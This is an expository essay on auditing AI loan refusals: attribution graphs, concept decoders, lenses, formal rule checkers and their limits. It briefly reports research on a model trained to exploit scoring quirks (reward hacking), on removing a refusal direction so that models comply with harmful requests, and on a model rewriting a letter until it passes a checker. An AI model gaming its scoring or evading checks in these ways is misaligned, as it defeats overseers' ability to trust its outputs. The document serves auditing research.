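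Finally, people label the remaining features by reading the passages where each one is active and checking which output tokens it promotes. They group similar features by hand because none of the automatic methods the researchers tried was sufficient. Labels are easy to get wrong. While studying how models add two-digit numbers, the researchers took one feature for "the sum ends in 5" when it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They caught the error because they could check all 10,000 such sums, but there is no comparable list of inputs for checking a feature labelled "cannot afford repayments".

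Labour is the larger obstacle for a lender, because the computing is done only once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with five million features for a model of nine billion weights would take about 3,800 hours on one high-end chip. A vendor that updated its model would need to repeat at least some of that work. Each graph also covers only one output token. One graph could cover the word "refuse", but a reasoning model that wrote sixty tokens first would need sixty more graphs to account for that text.

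### What the graphs have found

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the introductory example, the model is prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

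After settling how to label and group the features, they tested the chain on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento".

An auditor would like to do the same with the loan, by replacing the heavy-debt features with those from an applicant who owes little and seeing whether the answer changes to "approve". If it did, that would be much stronger evidence that the debt ratio was the reason than a sentence in a letter.

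Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as successes, but write that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is a rough estimate based on prompts they chose, so the rate for loan applications could be higher or lower. A method with a success rate close to that could not meet a requirement to trace every refusal.

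### Exact outputs from the wrong mechanism

The local replacement model matches the original exactly because its builders define the error nodes as whatever the transcoder missed. A transcoder with no features would also give an exact match, because the error nodes would supply every MLP output. The match therefore shows that the terms add up correctly, but not whether the named features account for the model's output.

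Even a transcoder with no error on a given prompt could compute the right numbers in a different way from the original model. Suppose the original model computes a risk score by doubling the debt ratio, and the transcoder computes it by adding 45. Both give 90 for an applicant with a 45% ratio. If she reduced her ratio to 30%, the original would give 60 and the transcoder 75. An auditor comparing them only on her actual application would see no difference.

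Ameisen and colleagues tested how well attribution graphs predict the influence of a model's features on one another. On 20 prompts, they removed features one at a time and measured the effect on other features. The rank correlation between the predicted influences and the measured effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs had put every effect in the right order. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features most affect which others.

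In a stricter test that compared the two models as wholes, the researchers made the same change inside the original and the local replacement, then checked whether later activations moved in the same way. One layer after the change, the directions of movement had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The differences grew at each further layer, and were much larger in the size of the effects than in their direction. Transcoders with more features did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size.

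Some of the successful experiments are also weaker evidence than they appear:

- The method of intervention guarantees some of the agreement. Direct effects between features follow from the same fixed weights as the graph, so only the knock-on effects are a real test.
- The researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their original strength, because setting them to zero barely changed the output.
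- They usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.
- They kept the attention patterns frozen during the tests as well.

If forcing the heavy-debt feature far below zero led to an approval, that would show only that the feature *can* change the loan decision. The lender claims that the feature's ordinary strength *did* change it, by roughly the amount in the graph. In the study of addition, the model correctly completed 36 + 59 with 95. Suppressing the features for a final 6 made it answer 98, which ends in 8 as the sum would if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should likewise have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph identified the right parts of the mechanism but did not exactly predict their combined effect.

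### Why information moved

Because the researchers freeze attention, the graph shows what information passed from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt", but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one.

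They found the same gap with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Investigating further by hand, they found three features that marked the correct option and showed that suppressing them affected the answer, but they could only hypothesize about the rest.

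The loan prompt closely resembles a multiple-choice question, since the lender's instruction offers two answers, "approve" and "refuse". The graph for this prompt might therefore show little more than the word "refuse" passing from the instruction to the output, while the reason for choosing it over "approve" lay in the frozen attention pattern.

Attention could also hide a breach of the postcode rule. If the postcode made the model rely more heavily on the line about late payments, the graph would accurately show a strong edge from "late payments" to "refuse", but it would show no edge from the postcode.

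Traces can have gaps elsewhere too. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. A badly scanned application might cause similar gaps.

The graphs also include only active features, although inactive ones can be decisive. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are normally active and the name of a well-known person suppresses them, so explaining a made-up answer means explaining why those features were off. If the postcode suppressed a feature that favoured approval, the graph for "refuse" would include neither the postcode nor that feature. To work around this, the researchers compare pairs of prompts and look for features active in only one. An auditor could do this with two applications that differ only in postcode.

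A feature may also be narrower than its label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features. A graph that lacks the feature an auditor has labelled "postcode" might still contain one for a particular district.

### Scores for the graphs, as of late 2026

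Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for how much of a graph the error nodes leave unexplained. *Completeness* measures each node separately, as in the 70% example, and averages the results, weighting nodes by their influence on the output. *Replacement* measures the share of influence that someone can trace from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node.

The second score is usually lower, because errors accumulate along a path. In the example, half of the node's input came from the heavy-debt feature, 20% from the token "45" and 30% from the error node. Suppose 70% of the heavy-debt feature's input comes from the text of the application and 30% from an error node. The share of the node's input that traces back to the application is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 55%, even though each node is 70% explained.

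Ameisen and colleagues list a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for one representative graph from the 18-layer model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports average scores of 0.902 and 0.617 on the same measures for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Older designs fix the number of features each layer uses or penalize active features. The new design fixes the total at 360 features per token and learns during training how to divide them among the layers. Most went to the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct. The best rival design scored 0.897 and 0.589 with 452 features per token.

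These figures suggest that, on prompts like these, someone could trace roughly three-fifths of the influence on an output from end to end. They do not show how far the field has moved since 2025, because the models and prompts differ. The transcoder left about 27% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained. Completeness can be high despite this, probably because much of that variation hardly affects the next token.

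Zhuo and colleagues averaged their scores over 100 prompts, keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly with a fairly rare word that had not appeared earlier in the prompt. This filter removes easy cases, but it would also remove the loan prompt, since "refuse" appears in the lender's instruction. The scores therefore don't cover outputs copied from options in the prompt, where frozen attention hides the most.

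A better score may also come partly from skipping steps, because cross-layer features shorten the paths in a graph. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. In another, the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next, and the cross-layer version collapsed them into one layer. The shorter graph is easier to read and has fewer places for errors to enter. But if the model does pass the information along seven times, the shorter graph misdescribes the model.

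### Neurons in disguise

Researchers developed transcoders because single neurons seemed to be poor units for a trace. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) complicate that argument in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. In 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they found that many features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. These *neuron features* are a minority in each transcoder, but they activate so often that they account for about half or more of all feature activity in the later layers.

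The transcoder's neuron features appear to be the part that reflects the model's own computation. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, researchers compared how the real MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, and so did its neuron features alone. All its other features together scored about 0.05.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. With about a million features each, the two transcoders in a pair shared only 22,000, and roughly half of those were neuron features. Two auditors who each trained a transcoder on the lender's model could therefore identify different parts of it, even before they tried to interpret those parts. Shi and colleagues cite a related warning that on several tests researchers use to judge features, sparse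 autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron is about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature when the neuron is strongly active, but that it responds to a mixture of things at weaker levels. They also tested two-word phrases. The best-matching transcoder feature responded to the intended phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. A lender would probably still want the transcoder for phrases like "debt ratio" and "late payments", though the researchers are unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases as single units.

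Their study covers only one common type of model, and mainly transcoders trained on one layer at a time. They also looked at two cross-layer transcoders and found preliminary signs that the connections across layers do not match the model's computation. If larger studies confirm this, the most readable graphs could be among the less faithful ones.

### Turning activations into words

An attribution graph takes an expert hours to interpret, and a regulator with thousands of refusals to check would prefer to ask a question and get an answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a system for this purpose. The system's encoder takes the activations at one layer of the model under study and reduces them to 16 active concepts per token, chosen from a list of 32,768. The decoder receives only these concepts and a question in plain English. Because the encoder does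 not receive the question, it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions.

The researchers trained both parts together on web text. The model under study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read a passage, and the decoder, a copy of that model with a small trained addition, had to predict the following words from the concepts alone. The researchers then trained the decoder further on questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as the user's job or marital status.

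Huang and colleagues call the answers auditable because anyone can trace them to a short list of concepts and inspect each one. In one case, the model refused a harmful request, citing the user's safety, but the decoder's answer pointed to legal liability, and concepts labelled with liability were active. The researchers suggest that liability was a hidden factor in the refusal.

The method establishes only the first of the two steps in that inference. The decoder's answer must depend on the listed concepts, because the decoder receives nothing else about the activations. But as with any decoded information, the refusal may not have depended on them. The training does not settle this, because predicting what comes next in a web page rewards the encoder for any useful information in the activations, whether or not the model uses it.

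Concept labels also need interpretation. In one test, a system message hinted that the user was male, and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. Two of the concepts listed as relevant were labeled "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'". Another automatic system had written these labels based on texts where each concept was active. An auditor checking whether a lender's model had guessed an applicant's sex would miss such labels by searching for the word "sex", and would have to work out that the names probably stood for maleness.

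#### Reading off what the model is about to say

A second family of methods, called *lenses*, converts activations into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues introduced one example, the J-lens, in July 2026. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes it as estimating how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the model's final layer, averaged over many texts and later positions. Applying that average effect to the activations from a particular run gives a score for every token. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the highest-scoring tokens as those the model is poised to say.

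If "debt" ranked high while the model read the loan application, the activations would contain a pattern that usually leads the model to mention debt later. That effect is an average over other texts, so the ranking does not show what the pattern did on this application. The ranking also favours information that the model tends to express in words, so it may miss a postcode that shifts the decision but that the model never mentions.

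Ordinary lenses show one token at a time, so "late payments" might appear only as "late". Gong and colleagues' method, Concept Lens, recovers whole phrases in two stages. It first asks the model to complete each high-ranking token into a phrase, given the original prompt. It then places each candidate phrase in a fixed, unrelated prompt, records the activations it produces, and scores how well they match the activations under study. In their example, a model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The J-lens ranks "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranks "black hole" first.

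Gong and colleagues tested five models on 2,400 prompts, each of which required an intermediate phrase that the prompt only hinted at. Concept Lens placed the right phrase among its top ten in 36.6% of cases when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens. An earlier method that relies on a ready-made list of phrases did so in 21.7% of cases. The test was fairly generous because a success at any of several middle layers counted. Most failures came from the first stage, which produces the candidate phrases. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the scoring stage placed it in the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and lens.

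An auditor with a particular suspicion could therefore do better than one without. She could add "poor neighbourhood" to the list of candidates and see where it ranked. Its absence from an ordinary search would be only weak evidence against her suspicion, since the search misses roughly half of the phrases it should find.

### A representation or another model's guess

A sentence about the activations is at best a label for a state the model computed with. The model that refused the loan never computed with the sentence itself, so the sentence is not an explicit representation in the sense an audit needs. On Kirsh's measure, the computation needed to read the label also counts. An auditor who needs a second language model with eight billion weights to learn that a state stands for heavy debt is far from reading that state directly.

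Unlike the correct key in Baker and colleagues' example of an encrypted file, which recovers the exact contents, a decoder can produce a fluent sentence that is wrong. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that when a language model describes an activation that researchers have inserted into it, familiar word associations can override what the activation contains. Given an activation that represents "two late payments", a decoder might describe a concern about reliability because the two ideas usually go together.

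Labels on an attribution graph are guesses too, made by people instead of a model. Either kind of guess becomes useful when someone can test a prediction based on it. Concept Lens phrases are easier to test than a description alone, because each comes with a set of numbers that the auditor can insert into the model. When Gong and colleagues replaced the numbers for one concept with those for another, the models' answers shifted towards the second concept. This is evidence that the models can use such representations, though the numbers come from an artificial prompt and may differ from what was active when the applicant was refused.

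Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature in six levels. The lower levels cover whether the information is present and whether a given decoder can recover it. The fifth requires that changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth requires that the account predict the results of changes that were not used to build it. A decoder's answer alone supports only lower-level claims, while a successful swap is evidence for the fifth level. Tracing a single refusal requires something close to the sixth. The perturbation tests suggest that attribution graphs meet that standard over short distances in the model but not over longer ones.

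### The six conditions

| Condition for a full trace | Attribution graph | Description in words |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded run | Possible if the lender also stores the transcoder, the pruning settings and the labels | Possible if the lender also stores the decoder or lens |
| Readable by a person | After pruning and hours of labelling | Immediately, though the wording may mislead |
| Used by the model | Partly confirmed by interventions, most reliably over a few layers | Unknown until somebody intervenes |
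| Known completeness | Scored, at about 0.6 from end to end on selected prompts | No score for a single output |
| Linked to constraints | No | No |
| Same result for a second auditor | Depends on the transcoder, its random starting values and the labels | Depends on how the decoder was trained |

The fourth row is the main advance over written reasoning, which doesn't show how much it leaves out. But the score measures only the gaps that error nodes represent. It counts frozen attention as fully explained, so a graph could score 1.0 and still omit why the model attended to the late payments.

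For the postcode rule, finding a relevant feature is more informative than not finding one. If a feature for the applicant's district appears in the graph, and suppressing it moves the logits towards approval by about the predicted amount, the lender would have to explain the district's influence, whatever its letter said. If no such feature appears, the postcode could still have acted through attention, an error node, an inactive feature or a feature with the wrong label. The auditor would then have to go back to changing the postcode and rerunning the application.

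## Linking an output to written constraints

To meet the audit requirement, the lender must show the auditor both how heavy debt led to a refusal and which written rule allowed or forbade the output. Suppose its policy contains two rules: refuse any applicant whose debt ratio exceeds 43%, and never use an applicant's postcode. The applicant's ratio is 45%, so the first rule forbids an approval. The lender still has to show that its system applied this rule and obeyed the other one.

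### Programs that derive their answers from rules

Older AI systems made this easy. A *rule-based system* stores facts and if-then rules in a formal language, and reaches its answers by applying the rules to the facts. For the refused applicant, such a program might go through three steps:

1. The application lists a monthly income of 4,000 and monthly repayments of 1,800.
2. The debt ratio is repayments divided by income, which gives 45%.
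3. Rule 1 requires a refusal when the ratio exceeds 43%, so the answer is "refuse".

As with the scorecard, these steps are the whole computation. The last one also cites the rule that decided the case.

The most ambitious system of this kind is Cyc, a project to write down human common sense as logic, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat led for four decades. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, report that Cyc produces a full trace for every argument it makes, including the source of each fact and rule. In one of their examples, the question is whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc explains its answer with the chain of rules it used, which includes "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile".

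Nearly all of Cyc's rules are true only by default, so a trace contains an argument rather than a proof, and there are often arguments for opposing conclusions. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, one rule supports the conclusion that he speaks Spanish at home, and a more specific rule about the city supports Basque. Cyc uses the more specific rule. A lending policy with a general debt limit and an exception for applicants with a guarantor has the same structure. A trace of a loan decision would then have to show both rules and why one prevailed.

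Lenat and Marcus estimate that writing Cyc's tens of millions of assertions by hand took about 2,000 person-years. Cyc's general theorem prover could in principle work on any of its rules, but the company switched it off after it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners that work within time limits. An auditor can trace any argument Cyc finds, but if Cyc finds no rule against an approval, it may have run out of time before finding one.

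A lender needs only its own credit policy, which a small program could apply quickly. Applications and refusal letters are harder to handle because they are in ordinary language, which a rule engine cannot read. Lenat and Marcus suggested using language models as translators, and tried it with GPT-3 on a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. GPT-3's formula treated the date as the thing that touched the object and had no term for "you". Newer models translate much better, but translation is still the weak point of systems that combine language models with logic.

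### Checking a draft answer against the policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has sold a hybrid of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. The engineers who built it explain the design in a paper by An, Bayless and colleagues, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. For the loan, it would work like this:

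1. A language model translates the written policy into formal rules and a list of variables. The debt rule becomes (=> (> debtRatio 43) (not loanApproved)), where the arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second".
2. People at the lender can review the rules, test them on examples and correct them.
3. When the lending model drafts a reply, three language models separately translate the application and the draft into premises, such as debtRatio = 45, and claims, such as "not loanApproved".
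4. If the translations agree, a *solver* compares them with the rules. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.
5. The service returns a result and the rules behind it.

To check the refusal, the solver tests whether the rule, the premise and the opposite claim, that the lender approved the loan, can all be true. They cannot, because a ratio of 45 triggers the rule, so the refusal follows from the policy.

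| Debt ratio | Draft answer | Result | What the service returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Refused | Valid | Rule 1, as support |
| 45% | Approved | Invalid | Rule 1, as the rule broken |
| 38% | Refused | Satisfiable | One scenario where the refusal is right and one where it is wrong |
| 38% | Approved | Satisfiable | One scenario where the approval is right and one where it is wrong |

The policy caps debt but doesn't specify who deserves a loan, so it allows either answer for an applicant at 38%. An auditor can therefore conclude that something other than the written rules decided the case.

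The solver can also catch errors that are hard to notice in fluent text. An and colleagues describe a park with discounts for seniors, a processing fee, tax, and cheap credits that reduce the discount. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can get in. The direct calculation gives $35.75, and two language models from 2025 accepted the answer "no". The solver found that she can get in by buying credits, which brings the cost down to about $35.34.

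The service gives each rule its own identifier and lets the lender deploy a fixed, numbered version of the policy. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a report also links every rule to particular statements in the source document. An auditor could trace the refusal to a rule and the rule to a sentence in the bank's policy, much as a reviewer of aircraft software traces a line of code to its requirement.

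But the solver did not make the decision. The model might have refused the applicant because of her postcode, and the refusal would still pass the solver's check because her ratio is above 43%. The rule justifies the output even if it played no part in the model's decision. The service also only reports its findings, so a contradicted draft goes out unless the lender's own software stops it. If the software stops it, the lender's system as a whole enforces the debt limit, even if nothing inside the model corresponds to that limit.

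Developers can instead put the formal rules into the model's prompt, as *VERAFI* (2025) does for a financial agent. The model may then follow the rules more often, but nothing checks its answer against them.

### What the 99% figure measures

In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS claimed the service was "up to 99%" accurate at detecting correct responses, and it repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The closest published measurement is in the paper by An and colleagues. They took questions about policy documents from a public dataset and altered some answers, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the claim. This gave 377 valid answers and 186 others. They tested each answer three times, for 1,689 decisions.

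| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many decisions avoided a false approval? | 1 − 10 / 1,689 | 99.4% |
| How many approved answers were valid? | 169 / 179 | 94.4% |
| How many valid answers did it approve? | 169 / 1,131 | 14.9% |
| How many decisions were right overall? | 717 / 1,689 | 42% |

An and colleagues call the first measure *soundness* and designed the service to maximise it. They acknowledge that it rewards abstention, since a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. They argue that a chatbot operator mostly wants to know how often customers will receive a wrong answer that the checker approved, and that a person or another round of drafting can handle the rest. That is reasonable for an operator, but an auditor holding one approved letter needs the second figure, which implies that about one approval in 18 was wrong. That share would be higher in a set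 with a larger proportion of wrong answers.

Language models could do nearly as well without a solver. A panel of three models that judged each answer reached a soundness of 98.2% and approved 32.4% of the valid answers, though it made 30 false approvals, compared with the checker's 10. *Position* (2026), which argues for symbolic checkers in systems that solve constraint problems, treats this as a difference in kind, because a learned judge gives only a probability where a sound solver gives a guarantee. Its example is a system that solved 95.08% of a set of competition mathematics problems, with a proof checker certifying every step.

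In mathematics, the statement to be proved can be fixed in formal language beforehand, but in lending, language models translate both the policy and the letter, so the guarantee for the whole process also depends on error rates. The hybrid's advantage for an audit is that its mistakes leave evidence. If a translator wrote debtRatio = 54 for an applicant with a ratio of 45%, the auditor could find the error by reading one line, whereas a panel might give only another written explanation.

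People can improve the results by correcting the rules. For an airline's refund policy, several hours of corrections raised soundness from 96.8% to 100%, and the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. That test had only 62 items, and the reviewers had already used about two-thirds of them while making corrections. Only 18 of the items were answers that the service should not have approved, so getting them all right is statistically compatible with a true false-approval rate as high as 15%. The main test used an unpublished version of the dataset, so outsiders cannot rerun it.

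The service can also send its objections back to the model for another draft. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of this raised the share of answers that the checker rated valid from 9% to 46%. With refusal letters, a model could keep rewriting its reason until the letter cites the debt limit, regardless of what led to the refusal. The letter could then pass the check without giving the factors the lender actually considered.

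### Errors that the proof cannot catch

According to AWS's documentation, the solver's step is mathematically sound, but the translation may contain errors. The proof covers only the formal statements, so it does not detect errors in them.

Some errors are simple mistakes of scale. In one of AWS's examples, one translation turns "5%" into 5 and another into 0.05. Suppose the lender's rule stores the limit as 0.43, and the translators write an applicant's 30% ratio as 30. The solver correctly finds that 30 is greater than 0.43 and certifies her refusal, citing Rule 1. By default, the service proceeds only if all three translations agree, but this doesn't help if all three make the same mistake. A rule that the ratio must lie between 0 and 1 would be a better safeguard, because it would make the value 30 impossible. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends limits of this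 kind.

Vague words are harder to handle. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* warns against source text such as "subject to manager approval" or "on a case-by-case basis". If the lender's policy requires "reasonable prospects of repayment", the logic could include a true-or-false variable called hasReasonableProspects, but a language model would have to set its value. The solver would then prove only the obvious point that a refusal follows from hasReasonableProspects = false. The applicant would want to contest the judgement the language model made when it set that value during translation.

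Software can sometimes detect the vagueness. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, a tool in which an ambiguous requirement shows up as several formal versions that are not equivalent. If the policy forbade loans to people with "recent" late payments, one version might count 12 months back and another 24. A solver could produce an example applicant for whom the two versions give different results, such as one who paid late 18 months ago, and the lender would have to choose between them. This works when a phrase has a few competing precise meanings, but less well for a word like "reasonable", which does not.

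Policies also spread their exceptions across sections. The airline's document first excludes refunds for passengers whose flight left without them, and later allows refunds in special cases. An and colleagues found that the automatic translation recorded the first rule without the exceptions. When they asked about a passenger denied boarding, the service reported a contradiction and identified the two rules responsible. The same kind of error would have gone unnoticed if no second rule had conflicted with it.

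A checker can also miss facts that no rule mentions. As AWS's Neha Rungta told AIwire for *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024), "You don't have the rules of the entire world." AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims a homework extension with a fake doctor's note. The checker might rate the claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. A forged payslip would pass a lender's checker in the same way.

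The check can also miss a wrong reason. The reasoning model's invented passage cited a 40% limit, but this lender's limit is 43%. The refusal is still valid at a ratio of 45%. Unless the policy has a variable for the limit itself, the proof does not cover the false sentence about 40%. The service may list that sentence among the parts it could not translate, which AWS advises customers to treat as a warning.

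Auditors who can't read formal logic need it translated back into English, which introduces new errors. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied cloud access rules, which determine who may use which resources. They found that language models explained these rules fluently but not precisely. Their tool simplifies a formally derived description, measures how much the simpler version differs from it, and uses the formal one if the difference is too large. In their user study, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

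### A rule about how the lender decides

This design doesn't work for Rule 2, the postcode rule. A solver can check an answer against Rule 1, but Rule 2 concerns how the lender reached the answer, and a letter refusing a loan can look the same whether or not the postcode played a part. The lender could add a variable for whether the letter mentions a postcode, but that would catch a violation only if the letter disclosed it.

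A precise version of Rule 2 would require that any two applications differing only in postcode receive the same answer. The lender could prove that a rule-based program meets this requirement, but it can only test a language model on individual pairs.

The lender can also enforce the rule by controlling what information each part of the system receives. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a workflow language in which each step receives only its declared inputs. The language separates steps that call a language model from steps that only move or combine data. A lender could use the same idea, with ordinary code for the arithmetic and the rules.

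| Step | Performed by | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract income, repayments and late payments | Language model | The whole application, including the postcode |
| 2. Compute the debt ratio | Ordinary code | Income and repayments |
| 3. Apply the lending rules | Ordinary code | Debt ratio and late payments |
| 4. Write the letter | Language model | The decision and the text of the rule |

An auditor can confirm from the declared inputs that Step 3 never received the postcode. Step 1 did receive it, and the model might read an unclear income figure as lower for some districts. But the auditor can check whether the model copied the income correctly from the payslip, which is a much narrower question than why it produced the word "refuse".

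This gain comes from dividing up the task, and it disappears if the lender lets the language model weigh everything in Step 3. Guan and colleagues also tested very little of what an auditor would care about. They report 100% accuracy on adding numbers in different bases, and they ran NormCode's own compiler as a NormCode workflow, but neither task involves a disputed decision or an outside reviewer.

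In *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), an AI agent must write a structured record of the claim, the evidence, the tests, what is missing and the verdict before it can save a memory, start a plan or change an obligation. The record also states the type of claim, because different types need different evidence. For example, "Applicants with ratios above 43% default more often" describes a pattern in past data. That pattern alone does not support the claim "This applicant would repay if she cleared one of her debts", which predicts the effect of a change.

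A lender with such records could show that no refusal took effect without a stated rule and verdict. The records would still depend on whatever wrote them, which could be another language model. Chang and Chang present the format and some worked examples, including a flood rescue in which the system delays a plan until a drone has checked the route. They describe the rescue as an illustration and leave the full evaluation to future work.

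An *ontology*, a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations allowed between them (such as "company files report"), can also supply constraints. Lunyakin (2026), in *Auditable by Construction*, used one to organise company filings so that a language model answering a financial question would receive evidence with a recorded path back to the page it came from. On 145 public test questions, answers were no more accurate than with ordinary keyword search, and only 10% to 12% were correct with any retrieval method tested.

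The ontology method's citations scored 0.515 out of 1, about 0.05 above keyword search, on a measure that combines how many of the cited sources were right and how many of the right sources were cited. Neither of the methods that followed the graph of companies and filings retrieved any evidence about the wrong company, while 17% to 20% of the evidence from the keyword methods came from other companies. Keeping to the right company's evidence is a written constraint that the software enforced on every run, and a lender could similarly leave postcodes out of the data a model can access. But roughly nine answers in ten were wrong, even though every piece of evidence had a complete path to its source. Lunyakin did not test the stages that need experts, including their review of the extracted facts, or the labels meant to separate causes from coincidences.

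### Proofs about effects in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes constraining an AI system's effects on the world, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

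For the lender, the world model might describe how household incomes, debts and interest rates change over time. The specification might require that no approved loan has more than a 5% chance of putting the household into arrears within two years. The verifier would have to prove that every approval meets this limit. The auditor could then use the proof to accept or reject each approval without needing to understand the lending model.

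The main objection is that the proof is only as reliable as the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has descriptions of people and physical environments accurate enough to support strong guarantees about them. If the lender's world model underestimated job losses, the proof would remain valid while households fell into arrears. Someone must formalise an economy as well as a policy, which is the translation problem on a larger scale.

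Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this by allowing world models that include uncertainty, proofs that only bound a probability, and different levels of strictness for each part. Using wide margins for error seems plausible for a machine with a narrow task and physics that engineers understand well. Lending has no laws like those of physics, and margins wide enough to cover a recession might rule out most loans. The proposal would also leave the postcode rule unenforced unless someone wrote fairness between applicants into the specification.

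### Rules that a model learned from a text

AI companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and both companies use such texts in training. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns the wording of safety policies and how to reason about them before it answers. Such a model can quote a rule as the reason for its answer, though the hint experiments show that a stated reason may not be the real one.

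The link between the rule and the output is looser here than with a checker. If the lender changes the checker's limit from 43% to 45%, the new limit applies to the next application. If it edits a document that a model learned from, nothing changes until somebody trains the model again, and even then the change might be incomplete. A rule in the prompt falls between the two. An auditor can delete it, rerun the application and see whether the answer changes, but the model can still fail to follow it. Some of these texts also contain few strict rules. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, for example, generally relies on explained values and judgement instead, with only a short list of absolute prohibitions.

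Training on a text might still leave something inside the model that researchers can find. The best-known candidate comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 open chat models and found that a single direction in each model's activations controlled refusals. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is good evidence that the models use the direction. But it represents refusal in general, so an auditor could not use it to determine which clause of a policy had applied.

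Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, came closer. They trained a model on invented documents describing quirks in the automatic systems that score models during training, and then trained it to exploit those quirks. With a sparse autoencoder, they found features that were active on the documents and again when the model exploited the quirks. The features seem to represent the topic of these quirks, which is more specific than refusal in general.

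Chang and Chang's complaint still applies to trained models, because a model does not expose whatever structure it learned in a form a reviewer can check. To show that the debt rule exists inside the lending model, a researcher would have to find a state that, when adjusted, moves the limit from 43% to, say, 50% without changing other decisions. No known published experiment has done this for a clause of a company's written specification.

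## Checking that a trace is true and that two auditors agree

A trace of the refusal contains claims about the model, for example that a state representing heavy debt pushed the answer towards "refuse". An auditor with access to the activations can test this claim by altering that state and observing the effect on the answer. She also has to check whether a second auditor would produce the same trace. If different traces of one refusal all look sound, a lender can commission a few and file the one that reads best.

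### A number the network holds but never uses

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network built so that a decoder can recover information from it that has no effect on the output. An equivalent for the loan is a network with three internal cells that adds up an applicant's monthly repayments on a mortgage, a car loan and a credit card. Its output is the sum of two of those cells.

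| Part | What it holds | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Mortgage, car loan, card | 1,100, 400, 300 | 600, 200, 100 |
| Cell A | Mortgage plus car loan | 1,500 | 800 |
| Cell B | Mortgage | 1,100 | 600 |
| Cell C | Car loan plus card | 700 | 300 |
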